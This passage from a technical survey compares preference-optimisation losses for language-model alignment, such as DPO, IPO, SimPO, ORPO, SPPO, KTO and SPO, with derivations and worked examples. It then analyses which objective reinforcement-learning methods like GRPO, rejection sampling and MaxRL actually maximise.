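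Kong and colleagues derive the DPO loss in another way, from an estimation problem with Gaussian distributions. They connect this problem to compressive sensing, the recovery of signals from few measurements. They argue that their interpretation, unlike the one based on RLHF, still holds when training imposes constraints on the model.

None of these derivations changes the gradient on any batch. A paper that derives the DPO loss from a new starting point may explain its behaviour better or justify it under weaker assumptions, but the training code stays the same. Asadi and colleagues also propose a different method, C2-DPO, which limits how much probability can move between the preferred and rejected responses. The DPO loss doesn't contain these constraints, and they can change the trained model.

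## Preference-optimisation losses compared

Most preference losses published since DPO keep its stored pairs and change the score, the link or the way the loss combines two scores. In the formulas below, $u$ is DPO's score for the preferred response, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and $v$ is its score for the rejected response. The margin is $\Delta = u - v$. The worked DPO example has $u = 0.2$ and $v = -0.3$.

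### IPO and SLiC: the same score with another link

IPO penalises the squared distance between the margin and a target, while DPO applies a logistic loss to the margin. Minimising either loss ranks a single pair the same way, but the optimal policies differ, as the best margins given earlier show.

The target itself needs more explanation, because published versions of IPO print it differently. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that at IPO's optimum the difference of log-ratios $\rho$ equals a difference of win rates divided by $\tau$, the weight of the KL penalty. Nobody observes the win rates, so they substitute one annotator's choice. If the two responses arrive in random order, $\rho$ has a target of $1/\tau$ when the annotator prefers the one listed first and 0 otherwise. The same pair could have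 arrived in either order, and averaging over both gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\right)^2 + \rho^2\right] = \left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The last term has no gradient, which leaves the familiar target of $1/(2\tau)$. Replacing the win rates with single choices preserves the expected gradient but not the gradient on each batch. The proof also requires both responses to be drawn independently from one policy. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) built some of its training data by sampling five responses and pairing the best with the worst, so IPO's derivation doesn't apply to those runs.

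He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, write IPO as $(\beta\rho - 1/\tau)^2$, with two settings instead of one. Only the product $\beta\tau$ affects the target, and their loss matches the original when that product is twice the original $\tau$.

Because IPO's target is finite, its loss can reach zero while a pair is still in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens when the reference model favours the rejected response by more than the target, measured in log-probability. For example, if the target is 5 and the reference model favours the rejected response by 1,000 to 1, that response is still 6.7 times as likely as the preferred one at zero loss.

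SLiC uses a hinge link, and Tang and colleagues' version of it likewise agrees with DPO only on the ranking. Meng and colleagues write the original, which has no reference policy and includes an SFT term, as

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

The hinge link needs the constant $\delta$ to start training. In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho examines a hinge loss with a reference policy but no constant, and points out that it is zero when training starts because the policy and reference are then identical. He adds that DPO's loss would also be very close to zero at that point, but it is 0.693. Each pair then has half its maximum weight in the gradient, so the logistic link needs no constant to start training.

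### SimPO and the uniform reference

SimPO's formula has no reference policy:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w - \ell_l) - \gamma\big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, remark in a footnote that one can treat it as having a uniform reference. The derivation is short. A reference that gives each of $V$ tokens the same probability assigns a response the log-probability $-|y|\log V$, so

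$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{unif}}(y|x)} = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x) + \beta\log V$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels from the margin. SimPO therefore gives the same loss on every batch as length-normalised DPO with a uniform per-token reference and a constant $\gamma$ subtracted from the margin.

Without length normalisation, the uniform reference doesn't cancel and leaves $\beta(|y_w| - |y_l|)\log V$ in the margin. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, a preferred response two tokens longer than the rejected one adds 2.35 to the margin, nearly five times the whole margin in the worked example. R-DPO, a variant that corrects for length, adds a term of the same kind, $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$, to DPO's margin. CPO has neither a reference nor length normalisation, so it is DPO with a uniform reference only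 if both responses are equally long.

Cho gets a similar loss by giving the reference its own weight. The margin is then $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratio between the two responses, minus $\gamma'$ times the reference's log-ratio. This is ordinary DPO whose reference is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\gamma'/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to 1. Cho describes SimPO as the case $\gamma' = 0$ plus a constant margin. This description omits SimPO's length normalisation, which makes the uniform reference cancel.

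The identity relates SimPO to length-normalised DPO, and an example shows that both differ from plain DPO. In the worked example, the chosen and rejected responses have log-probabilities of −20 and −31. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0$ in SimPO, the SimPO margin is 2.2 if both responses have ten tokens. If the rejected response has twenty tokens instead, its score rises from −6.2 to −3.1 and the SimPO margin falls to −0.9, while DPO's margin stays at 0.5.

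The optimal policies differ too. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the only responses and 70% of annotators prefer $a$. With the same settings, SimPO's optimum produces $b$ once in about 4,800 samples if $a$ has ten tokens and $b$ has twenty, but once in about 70 if the lengths are swapped. DPO's optimum doesn't depend on length. Meng and colleagues observed a related difference in trained models. After DPO, the preferred response had the higher average log-likelihood in only about half of the training pairs.

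The constant $\gamma$ makes a further change. Write $\Delta$ for the difference of SimPO scores before subtracting $\gamma$. If a fraction $\eta$ of annotators prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest when

$$\eta\,\sigma(\gamma - \Delta) = (1-\eta)\,\sigma(\gamma + \Delta)$$

With $\eta = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, this gives an optimum of 1.431 instead of 0.847. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 1.431 corresponds to a preference of 81%, so $\gamma$ makes the policy fit a larger majority than the actual 70%. Meng and colleagues recommend values of $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5, which put the optimum between 1.09 and 1.85 for the same annotators.

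Meng and colleagues call $\gamma$ a "target reward margin" and compare it with IPO's target. However, IPO reduces the difference in a pair's scores when it exceeds the target, while SimPO still has half its maximum gradient weight at $\Delta = \gamma$ and keeps increasing the difference. SimPO's score isn't new either. They acknowledge that RRHF, an earlier ranking loss, used a similar length-normalised log-likelihood. The combination of this score with a logistic link and $\gamma$ distinguishes SimPO.

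### ORPO, ASFT and an identity for any pair of scores

ORPO and ASFT both add an alignment term to an SFT loss. Let $p$ and $q$ be the length-normalised probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. ORPO applies the logistic loss to the difference of their log-odds. ASFT applies it to each log-odds separately:

$$A_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\log\tfrac{p}{1-p} - \log\tfrac{q}{1-q}\right), \qquad A_{\mathrm{ASFT}} = -\log\sigma\left(\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\right) - \log\sigma\left(-\log\tfrac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

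The logistic function undoes the log-odds, since $\sigma(\log\frac{p}{1-p}) = p$. ASFT's term is therefore $-\log p - \log(1-q)$, which Gorbatovski and colleagues identify as binary cross-entropy with the label "good" for one response and "bad" for the other. For ORPO, writing out the logistic function gives

$$A_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + q(1-p)} = A_{\mathrm{ASFT}} + \log\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big]$$

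At $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$, ASFT's term is $-\log 0.42 = 0.868$, the correction is $\log 0.54 = -0.616$, and ORPO's term is 0.251 after rounding. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove the same identity, although one line of their proof is missing a minus sign.

In the earlier truth table for ORPO, the row in which only the preferred response is valid has probability 0.42, and the two rows in which exactly one response is valid have a total probability of 0.54. ASFT increases the first probability, while ORPO increases the ratio of the first to the second.

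The correction is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive, and ASFT's term is an upper bound on ORPO's. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that minimising ASFT "automatically minimizes" ORPO. That holds only in the limit where both losses reach zero. Before that limit, a training step can lower ASFT's term while raising ORPO's. For example, if $p$ moves from 0.6 to 0.65 and $q$ from 0.3 to 0.35, ASFT's term falls from 0.868 to 0.862, but ORPO's rises from 0.251 to 0.255.

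The whole ASFT loss, with its SFT term and weight $\lambda$, is

$$-(1+\lambda)\log p - \lambda\log(1-q)$$

On every batch, ASFT's loss equals a weighted sum of a length-normalised SFT loss and an unlikelihood loss, an older penalty on the probability of unwanted text. Its odds ratios therefore only change how the loss is written. ORPO's correction term cannot be reduced this way.

Gorbatovski and colleagues multiply the log-odds in both losses by a new setting $\beta$. The simple form $-\log p - \log(1-q)$ is then lost, but the identity survives in a more general version that holds for any two numbers:

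$$-\log\sigma(u - v) = -\log\sigma(u) - \log\sigma(-v) + \log\big[\sigma(u)\sigma(-v) + \sigma(-u)\sigma(v)\big]$$

With DPO's scores of 0.2 and −0.3, the first two terms on the right sum to 1.152 and the last is −0.678, which gives DPO's loss of 0.474. Every pairwise logistic loss has a pointwise counterpart of this kind, and the last term is the difference between them.

### SPPO and the absolute level of the scores

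Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, derived SPPO from a game in which two policies compete to produce the response that annotators prefer. Training proceeds in rounds. The current policy $\pi_t$ generates several responses to each prompt, a preference model estimates how often each would beat the others, and the next policy minimises

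$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t) + \log Z(x)\right)^2$$

Here $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the win rate, $\eta$ is a step size rather than a preference rate, and $Z$ is the sum that makes the target probabilities add up to 1. The loss contains no difference between two responses. It is zero when the new policy is proportional to $\pi_t\, e^{\eta P}$.

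That is the RLHF optimum for a reward equal to the win rate, with $\pi_t$ as the reference and $\beta = 1/\eta$. It is also IPO's optimum if $\pi_t$ is both the reference and the source of the pairs. Hu and colleagues use the reference policy as the opponent when they define IPO's reward. So in each round, IPO and this exact form of SPPO have the same optimal policy but different gradients. For example, suppose $\pi_t$ gives $a$ and $b$ equal probability, 70% of annotators prefer $a$, and $\eta = 10$. If a response ties with itself, the win rates are 0.6 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$, and both optimal policies produce $a$ 88% of the time.

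Wu and colleagues trained a different version, which replaces $\log Z$ with $\eta/2$ because estimating $Z$ takes a lot of computation. The replacement is accurate when every response wins about half its comparisons. In the example, $\eta/2$ is 5 but $\log Z$ is 5.43. The targets for the two log-ratios become +1 and −1, and the first is impossible to reach because it would require a probability of 1.36. The best achievable policy produces $a$ 83% of the time, not 88%.

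The constant does not change the expected update on the first training step of a round, because it acts as a baseline for responses drawn from the current policy. Wu and colleagues use this to connect SPPO with policy gradients. On later steps, the responses no longer come from the current policy, so the choice of constant can change the expected update.

If each prompt has one labelled pair, SPPO reduces to a form that one can compare directly with DPO. Set $\beta = 1/\eta$, treat $\pi_t$ as the reference, and give the winner a win rate of 1 and the loser 0. With a factor of ½ in front, the loss is

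$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(u - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(v + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(u - v - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(u + v)^2$$

The first term on the right is IPO's squared error on the margin, with a target of 1. The second pulls the sum of the scores towards zero, which fixes their absolute level. In the worked example, both sides equal 0.065. If both log-probabilities fall by 5, the scores become −0.3 and −0.8, and the SPPO loss rises to 0.365. The margin hasn't changed, so the DPO loss stays at 0.474.

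This contradicts Opal, the program described earlier, which assigns SPPO the same standard form as DPO. The two losses differ on single batches, as the lowered probabilities show. They also have different minima when labels conflict. If 70% of the labels favour one response, the SPPO pair loss is lowest at scores of 0.2 and −0.2, a margin of 0.4, compared with 0.847 for DPO. Opal separates IPO from DPO because of IPO's squared link, which SPPO also contains. Opal's published classification of SPPO can hold only at the level of ranking.

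He et al. write the pair loss with a general constant $c$ in place of ½, which changes the second term to $\frac{1}{4}(u + v - 1 + 2c)^2$ and leaves the margin term unchanged. So the approximation of $\log Z$ affects only the level. According to Wu et al., REBEL, another iterative method, fits the difference between two win rates, so $\log Z$ cancels and no term for the level remains.

Gorbatovski and colleagues write Cal-DPO, a later variant, as the DPO loss at $\beta = 1$ plus $(\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \mp \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ for each of the two responses. The two squares sum to SPPO's hard-label pair loss (without the factor of ½) divided by $\beta^2$, so on stored pairs Cal-DPO is the sum of two known losses.

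*S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changes SPPO in two ways. First, it moves a win rate towards 0.5 when the competing responses have similar meanings, so that a win rate of 0.95 becomes 0.545 at a similarity of 0.9. Editing the labels before running ordinary SPPO would give the same gradients. Second, it penalises similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses. This term is new, because no function of the responses' log-probabilities can reproduce it.

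### Losses that judge each response separately

KTO, BCO and NCA also depend on each score by itself. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) notes a practical consequence for KTO, which can train on responses marked good or bad without any pairs. For comparison with DPO, Wu and colleagues give a simplified KTO loss for one good and one bad response:

$$\sigma(c - u) + \sigma(v - c)$$

where $c$ is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. Signs are easy to get wrong here. Meng and colleagues' table of losses prints the second part of KTO as $+\lambda_l\,\sigma(c - v)$, which falls as $v$ rises and would train the model to produce the rejected response.

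KTO's link is the logistic function without the logarithm, which changes the optimum. Suppose a response is marked good 70% of the time and $c$ is held constant. Its average loss is $0.3 + 0.4\,\sigma(c - u)$, which keeps decreasing as $u$ grows, so no finite $u$ minimises it. The same is true of a response marked good 51% of the time. KTO therefore moves all the probability to the majority's choice, while DPO stops at a finite margin, so their optimal policies differ.

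Gorbatovski and colleagues give APO-Zero as $-\sigma(u) + \sigma(v)$. Since $-\sigma(u) = \sigma(-u) - 1$, this is simplified KTO with $c = 0$, minus a constant. The two losses have the same gradient on every batch as long as $c$ is zero, which is true at the start of training but not afterwards.

BCO (Binary Classifier Optimization) restores the logarithm. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma(u - \delta) - \log\sigma(\delta - v)$$

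where $\delta$ is midway between the average scores of good and bad responses. Subtracting $\delta$ from both scores doesn't change DPO's margin, so the general identity above shows that BCO is an upper bound on DPO for any $\delta$. How close the relation is depends on the data that enter the average. If $\delta$ comes only from the current pair, then $u - \delta = \Delta/2$ and $\delta - v = \Delta/2$, and the loss becomes $-2\log\sigma(\Delta/2)$. This is DPO with half the $\beta$ and twice the weight. If $\delta$ averages over many pairs, the loss is pointwise again. A test of BCO on one pair at a time could easily lead somebody to declare it identical to DPO.

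NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) invites the same mistake in a different form. Gorbatovski and colleagues give its loss as

$$-\log\sigma(u) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-u) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-v)$$

The middle term pulls the preferred response's score $u$ down, and with a single label the loss is lowest at $u = \log 2$, or 0.693. If 70% of annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, the loss is lowest when $a$ scores $\log 1.4$ and $b$ scores $\log 0.6$. The margin between them is $\log(1.4/0.6) = 0.847$, the same as DPO's, and the two margins match at every preference rate. The optimal policies are also identical when $\beta = 1$ and the reference gives $a$ and $b$ equal probability.

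DPO and NCA no longer agree when a third response is added. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, a uniform reference, $\beta = 1$ and equal numbers of all three pairs, DPO's optimum reproduces the reward gaps of 1 and 1. NCA gives each response a score equal to the logarithm of twice its win rate, so its gaps are 0.48 and 0.95. The resulting policies are (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) for DPO and (0.54, 0.33, 0.13) for NCA. Both rank the responses in the same order, but DPO produces the best response more often. Two-response examples are convenient for finding differences between losses, but agreement on one is only weak evidence that the losses are equivalent.

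A pointwise term can also be hard to recognise behind an unfamiliar function. *Suan* starts from the gradients that its designers want and works back to a loss. Its regulariser is $\log\cosh(s/2)$ for each response, where $s = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. But

$$\log\cosh\tfrac{s}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-s) - \log 2$$

so this is binary cross-entropy with a label of ½, which pulls both responses towards their reference probabilities. The other half of the loss is a logistic margin without a reference, plus a constant $\tau$. The plus sign makes $\tau$ the opposite of SimPO's $\gamma$. At $\tau = 1$ and a 70% preference, this half alone has its optimum at 0.58, below the usual 0.847. *Suan* thus assembles known parts, although none of the losses above has the same combination.

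Gorbatovski and colleagues report that whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise predicts benchmark results better than the choice of score does. The formulas give a reason to expect some difference, whatever its size, because a pointwise loss sets a level for each response, and those levels may conflict with each other or with the requirement that probabilities add up to 1.

### An audit of a loss from 2025

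Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, proposes "stable preference optimization", or SPO. The argument starts from DPO's own derivation, in which the optimal policy satisfies

$$\rho = \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The right-hand side is finite, but the DPO loss on a single pair keeps falling as $\rho$ grows. Tan calls this a contradiction, which is true only if every annotator agrees. If 70% of annotators prefer one response, the average DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.847, which is the finite reward difference that the theory requires. Azar and colleagues had already made the narrower and correct objection about unanimous preferences, discussed earlier.

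The obvious loss for the condition above is a squared error with a separate target for each pair, $(\rho - (r_w - r_l)/\beta)^2$. Tan writes down this loss and then sets it aside. It is the regression in REBEL applied to stored pairs, and it is also reward distillation, which trains the policy's implied reward differences to match those of a separate reward model. With the same data, reference and rewards, all three have the same gradient on every batch, up to a constant factor.

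Tan has no reward model, however, and absorbs the unknown reward difference into $\beta$. The target becomes $1/\beta$ for every pair, and a squared error with that target is IPO with $\tau = \beta/2$. Azar and colleagues posted the first version of their IPO paper on 18 October 2023, almost two years before the date on Tan's, and Tan doesn't cite it. So the finite target, which Tan presents as the main idea, isn't new.

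The proposed loss is not a squared error, though. With $X = \beta\rho$ and $W = \alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}$, it is

$$L_{\mathrm{SPO}} = -X e^{-X} - W e^{-W}$$

The first term is a function of the margin, with its minimum at $X = 1$. The table compares its slope with the slopes of DPO and of IPO with the same target.

| Margin $X$ | DPO | IPO, $(X-1)^2$ | SPO, first term |
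|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.98 | −10 | −273 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.047 | +4 | +0.10 |
| 5 | −0.0067 | +8 | +0.027 |

Above the target, SPO pushes in the same direction as IPO but far more weakly. Below zero, SPO's slope grows exponentially, so a mislabelled pair has 273 times as much weight at $X = -4$ as at $X = 0$, compared with about twice as much under DPO and five times as much under IPO. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of stability.

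The expected losses also differ. When one response is preferred 70%, 90% and 100% of the time, the first term's best margins are 0.21, 0.52 and 1, while IPO's are 0.4, 0.8 and 1. Changing $\beta$ cannot make them match. But if every pair has a single, uncontradicted label and the model can reach every target, the two losses have the same minimum.

In the main theoretical argument, Tan differentiates the losses with respect to $\Pi$, the probability of the rejected response, and finds that DPO's derivative contains a factor of $1/\Pi$, which grows without limit as $\Pi$ approaches zero. But training adjusts the model's parameters, and the derivative of $\Pi$ with respect to a parameter contains a factor of $\Pi$, which cancels the $1/\Pi$. The weight on $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ in DPO never exceeds $\beta$.

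Even on its own terms, the comparison doesn't favour SPO. Tan states that $e^{-X}$ decays much faster than $1/\Pi$ grows. But $X$ contains $-\beta\log\Pi$, so $e^{-X}$ is proportional to $\Pi^{\beta}$, and $e^{-X}/\Pi$ still grows without limit as $\Pi$ approaches 0 whenever $\beta$ is below 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected response's probability must fall by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$ to raise $X$ from 0 to 5, while $e^{-X}$ falls by a factor of only 148. DPO's derivative contains nearly the same exponential at large margins, and at $X = 5$ the derivative is about a quarter the size of SPO's.

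The second term, $-We^{-W}$, depends only on the rejected response and makes the loss pointwise. Its minimum is at $W = 1$, where the rejected response's log-ratio is $-1/\alpha$. Combined with the margin target, this sets the preferred response's log-ratio to $1/\beta - 1/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the preferred response must become less probable than under the reference policy, one of the failures the loss is meant to prevent. Tan gives no values for $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Conflicting labels are also a problem, because the term pulls any response that an annotator has ever rejected towards the same reduction in probability, even if 70% of annotators preferred it.

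SPO is not a rewritten IPO, because its link and its penalty on the rejected response differ from IPO's in ways that change the optimum as well as the gradients. But the evidence doesn't show that these two differences help. Tan compares SPO only with SFT and DPO, and any advantage over DPO could come from the finite target, which IPO already had.

### Verdicts by level

The ranking verdicts apply to one pair of responses at a time, because conflicting preferences among three responses can reverse an order. The matches for BCO and NCA hold only under the special conditions in the table.

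| Loss | What differs from DPO | Closest match, and its level | Witness against a stricter claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Link | DPO: same ranking | Best margins 0.4 and 0.8, against 0.847 and 2.197 |
| SLiC, with a reference and no SFT term | Link | DPO: same ranking | Best margin is 1 at both 70% and 90% |
| SimPO | Score and constant $\gamma$ | Length-normalised DPO with a uniform per-token reference and $\gamma$: every batch | Margins of 2.2 and −0.9 where plain DPO has 0.5 twice |
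| ORPO | Score and SFT term | ASFT: an upper bound, not an equivalence | ASFT's term falls to 0.862 while ORPO's rises to 0.255 |
| ASFT | Score, pointwise form and SFT term | SFT plus unlikelihood: every batch | None, since the match is exact |
| SPPO, exact $\log Z$ | Win rates, squared link, pointwise form | IPO on pairs from the same policy: same optimal policy | IPO ignores a shift in both scores |
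| SPPO, constant ½ | As above, with an approximate level | IPO: same ranking | Best policy gives $a$ 83% of the time, against 88% |
| KTO | Link and pointwise form | APO-Zero: every batch, while $c = 0$ | No finite optimum at 70%, unlike DPO |
| BCO | Pointwise form | DPO at half the $\beta$: every batch, if $\delta$ comes from one pair | A shared $\delta$ makes the loss depend on each score |
| NCA | Pointwise form | DPO: same optimal policy, for two equally likely responses at $\beta = 1$ | Gaps of 0.48 and 0.95 with three responses, against 1 and 1 |
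| SPO, first term only | Link | IPO: same optimal policy, if labels never conflict and the model can reach every target | Best margins 0.21 and 0.52, against 0.4 and 0.8 |

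## Reinforcement-learning objectives for checkable answers

Preference losses need somebody to choose between two responses. When a program can check an answer, as in arithmetic or coding, developers usually skip these comparisons. They sample several answers from the current model and make the right ones more probable. The methods for doing this differ mainly in the advantage, the number that multiplies each answer's gradient. In October 2025, Davis and Recht showed that the choice of advantage also determines what training maximises, though designers tend to justify it as a way to reduce noise. Readers can use this result to compare two methods without following either derivation.

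### From an advantage to an objective

Take one prompt with pass probability $p$ and draw $M$ answers from the current policy. A training step moves the parameters along

$$\frac{Z_1 g_1 + Z_2 g_2 + \dots + Z_M g_M}{M}$$

where $Z_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of its log-probability. Now pick one answer and let $s$ be the number of right answers among the other $M-1$. Suppose the method gives the chosen answer an advantage of $b_s$ if it is right and $a_s$ if it is wrong. Since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$, right answers contribute $b_s\nabla p$ on average and wrong ones $a_s\nabla(1-p)$, so the total is $(b_s - a_s)\nabla p$. Averaging over $s$, which follows a binomial distribution, gives an expected step of $h'(p)\,\nabla p$, with

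$$h'(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{M-1}(b_s - a_s)\binom{M-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{M-1-s}$$

By the chain rule, this step is the gradient of $h(p)$. Every method of this kind therefore maximises the average of some function $h$ of the pass probability, and the differences $b_s - a_s$ determine $h$. The table gives them for groups of four answers. $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $K$ is the number of right answers in the group.

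| Method | Advantage | $s=0$ | $s=1$ | $s=2$ | $s=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $R$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RLOO | $R$ minus the mean reward of the other answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | $M/K$ if right, 0 if wrong | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| GRPO | $R$ minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation | 1.73 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.73 |

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, and RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out") adds a baseline to it. Rejection sampling averages the gradient over the right answers and skips the prompt if there are none.

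The polynomials that multiply the differences are linearly independent, so two methods with the same $M$ have the same expected gradient exactly when their rows in the table agree, up to one constant factor. Davis and Recht also use the formula in reverse. To target a chosen smooth $h$, they set $b_s - a_s$ to $h'(s/(M-1))$, which approximates $h$ more closely as $M$ grows.

### What the common methods maximise

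REINFORCE has a difference of 1 throughout, so $h'(p) = 1$ and $h(p) = p$. For rejection sampling, $b_s = M/(s+1)$ and $a_s = 0$, and the sum simplifies to

$$h'(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^M}{p}$$

The derivative of $h$ approaches $1/p$ as $M$ grows, so $h$ approaches $\log p$ plus a constant. In a large GRPO group, the mean reward is close to $p$ and the standard deviation close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The advantages of a right and a wrong answer then differ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives $1/(p(1-p))$, the derivative of the log-odds.

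| Method | $h(p)$ | $h'(0.1)$ | $h'(0.5)$ | $h'(0.9)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, RLOO | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, 16 samples | near $\log p$ | 8.15 | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| Rejection sampling, no limit on samples | $\log p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| GRPO, large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| GRPO with the variance, large groups | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 |

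Only the ratios within a row matter. Rejection sampling gives a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 nine times the weight of one at 0.9. GRPO gives those two prompts equal weight and gives less to the prompt at 0.5.

However, a large weight can still produce a small update, because the weight multiplies $\nabla p$, which is usually small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. If $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a quantity the model adjusts, then $\nabla p = p(1-p)\nabla z$. At the three pass probabilities, the resulting coefficient of $\nabla z$ is 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09 for REINFORCE, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 for GRPO, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for the logarithm. For log-odds, it is 1 at every pass probability. In this case, GRPO still concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty, but less than REINFORCE does.

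GRPO implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. As this constant increases, $h$ becomes more like $p$, so the constant also affects the objective.

### When the choice of h matters

With a single prompt, $h$ has no effect on the solution. Every $h$ in the table increases with $p$, so maximising $h(p)$ is the same as maximising $p$, and the expected step always points along $\nabla p$. A model with unlimited capacity can also reach $p = 1$ on every prompt, however the prompts are weighted. Davis and Recht therefore compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between logistic and hinge loss for classification, and see no reason to prefer any $h$ to $p$ itself.

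The three methods can push the same model in different directions when improving results on one prompt worsens them on another. For example, a parameter change might raise one prompt's pass probability from 0.1 to 0.11 and lower another's from 0.5 to 0.485. This is a loss of 0.005 under REINFORCE, a small gain of about 0.033 − 0.030 = 0.003 under GRPO, and a larger gain of about 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07 under the logarithm.

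The final policy can differ too. Suppose a small model cannot distinguish between two prompts and answers "A" to both with probability $t$. "A" is right for the first prompt, which makes up two-thirds of the training data, and "B" is right for the second. REINFORCE maximises $\frac{2}{3}t + \frac{1}{3}(1-t)$, so it ends at $t = 1$ and the model always gets the second prompt wrong. GRPO gives the same result because its weights for the two prompts are equal at every $t$, so the more common prompt still determines the solution. The logarithmic objective has its maximum at $t = 2/3$. With rejection sampling, drawing more samples per prompt reduces the noise and also changes the solution, with $t$ equal to 1 for two samples, 0.81 for three and 0.67 for sixteen.

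### Is Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning new?

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) appeared in February, four months after Davis and Recht's paper. It proposes MaxRL, a method that approximates $\nabla\log p$ instead of $\nabla p$. The paper starts from the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

and keeps the first $T$ terms. The derivative of the shortened series is $1 + (1-p) + \dots + (1-p)^{T-1}$, which adds up to $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$. To estimate the gradient, the method draws $T$ answers, averages $\nabla\log\pi$ over the right ones, and returns zero if there are none.

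This basic estimator is rejection sampling with $T$ samples, so the two have the same gradient on every batch and the weight is exactly $(1-(1-p)^M)/p$. The objectives also match, because Davis and Recht's is $\log p + \sum_{r>M}(1-p)^r/r$ plus a constant, and the first two terms sum to the shortened series. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* credits them with results about "asymptotic limits" and presents the exact match at each finite sample count as its own contribution. This is inaccurate, because Davis and Recht's formula is already exact for every $M$.

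The paper does add the interpretation that each term of the series corresponds to pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. The gradient of $\log p$ is the sum of $\frac{1}{k}\nabla\text{pass@}k$ over all $k$, and REINFORCE keeps only the first term.

The version the paper recommends for practice also differs slightly from rejection sampling. Its advantage is $(R - \hat r)/\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is the fraction of right answers in the group, and it still skips prompts with no right answer. With one right answer out of four, the right answer gets an advantage of 3 and each wrong one gets −1, while rejection sampling gives 4 and 0. The row of differences is 3, 2, 1.33 and 1, so only the first entry changes. In general, the change subtracts $(1-p)^{M-1}$ from the weight, leaving $(1-(1-p)^{M-1})/p$. The practical version therefore has the same expected gradient as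 rejection sampling with one fewer sample, as the paper acknowledges. With 16 samples and $p = 0.1$, its weight is 7.94, compared with 8.15 for rejection sampling.

The experiments are the larger contribution, and they are evidence that $h$ matters. On ImageNet image classification, the researchers could compare MaxRL with exact maximum likelihood. MaxRL closely followed ordinary cross-entropy training when given enough samples, while REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from a low initial pass probability even with many samples. In a maze task with a 3-million-parameter model, MaxRL with four samples per prompt did better than RLOO with 128. On GSM8K with a 360-million-parameter model, RLOO and GRPO improved faster and peaked after about 10 passes through the data, but MaxRL overtook them at about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

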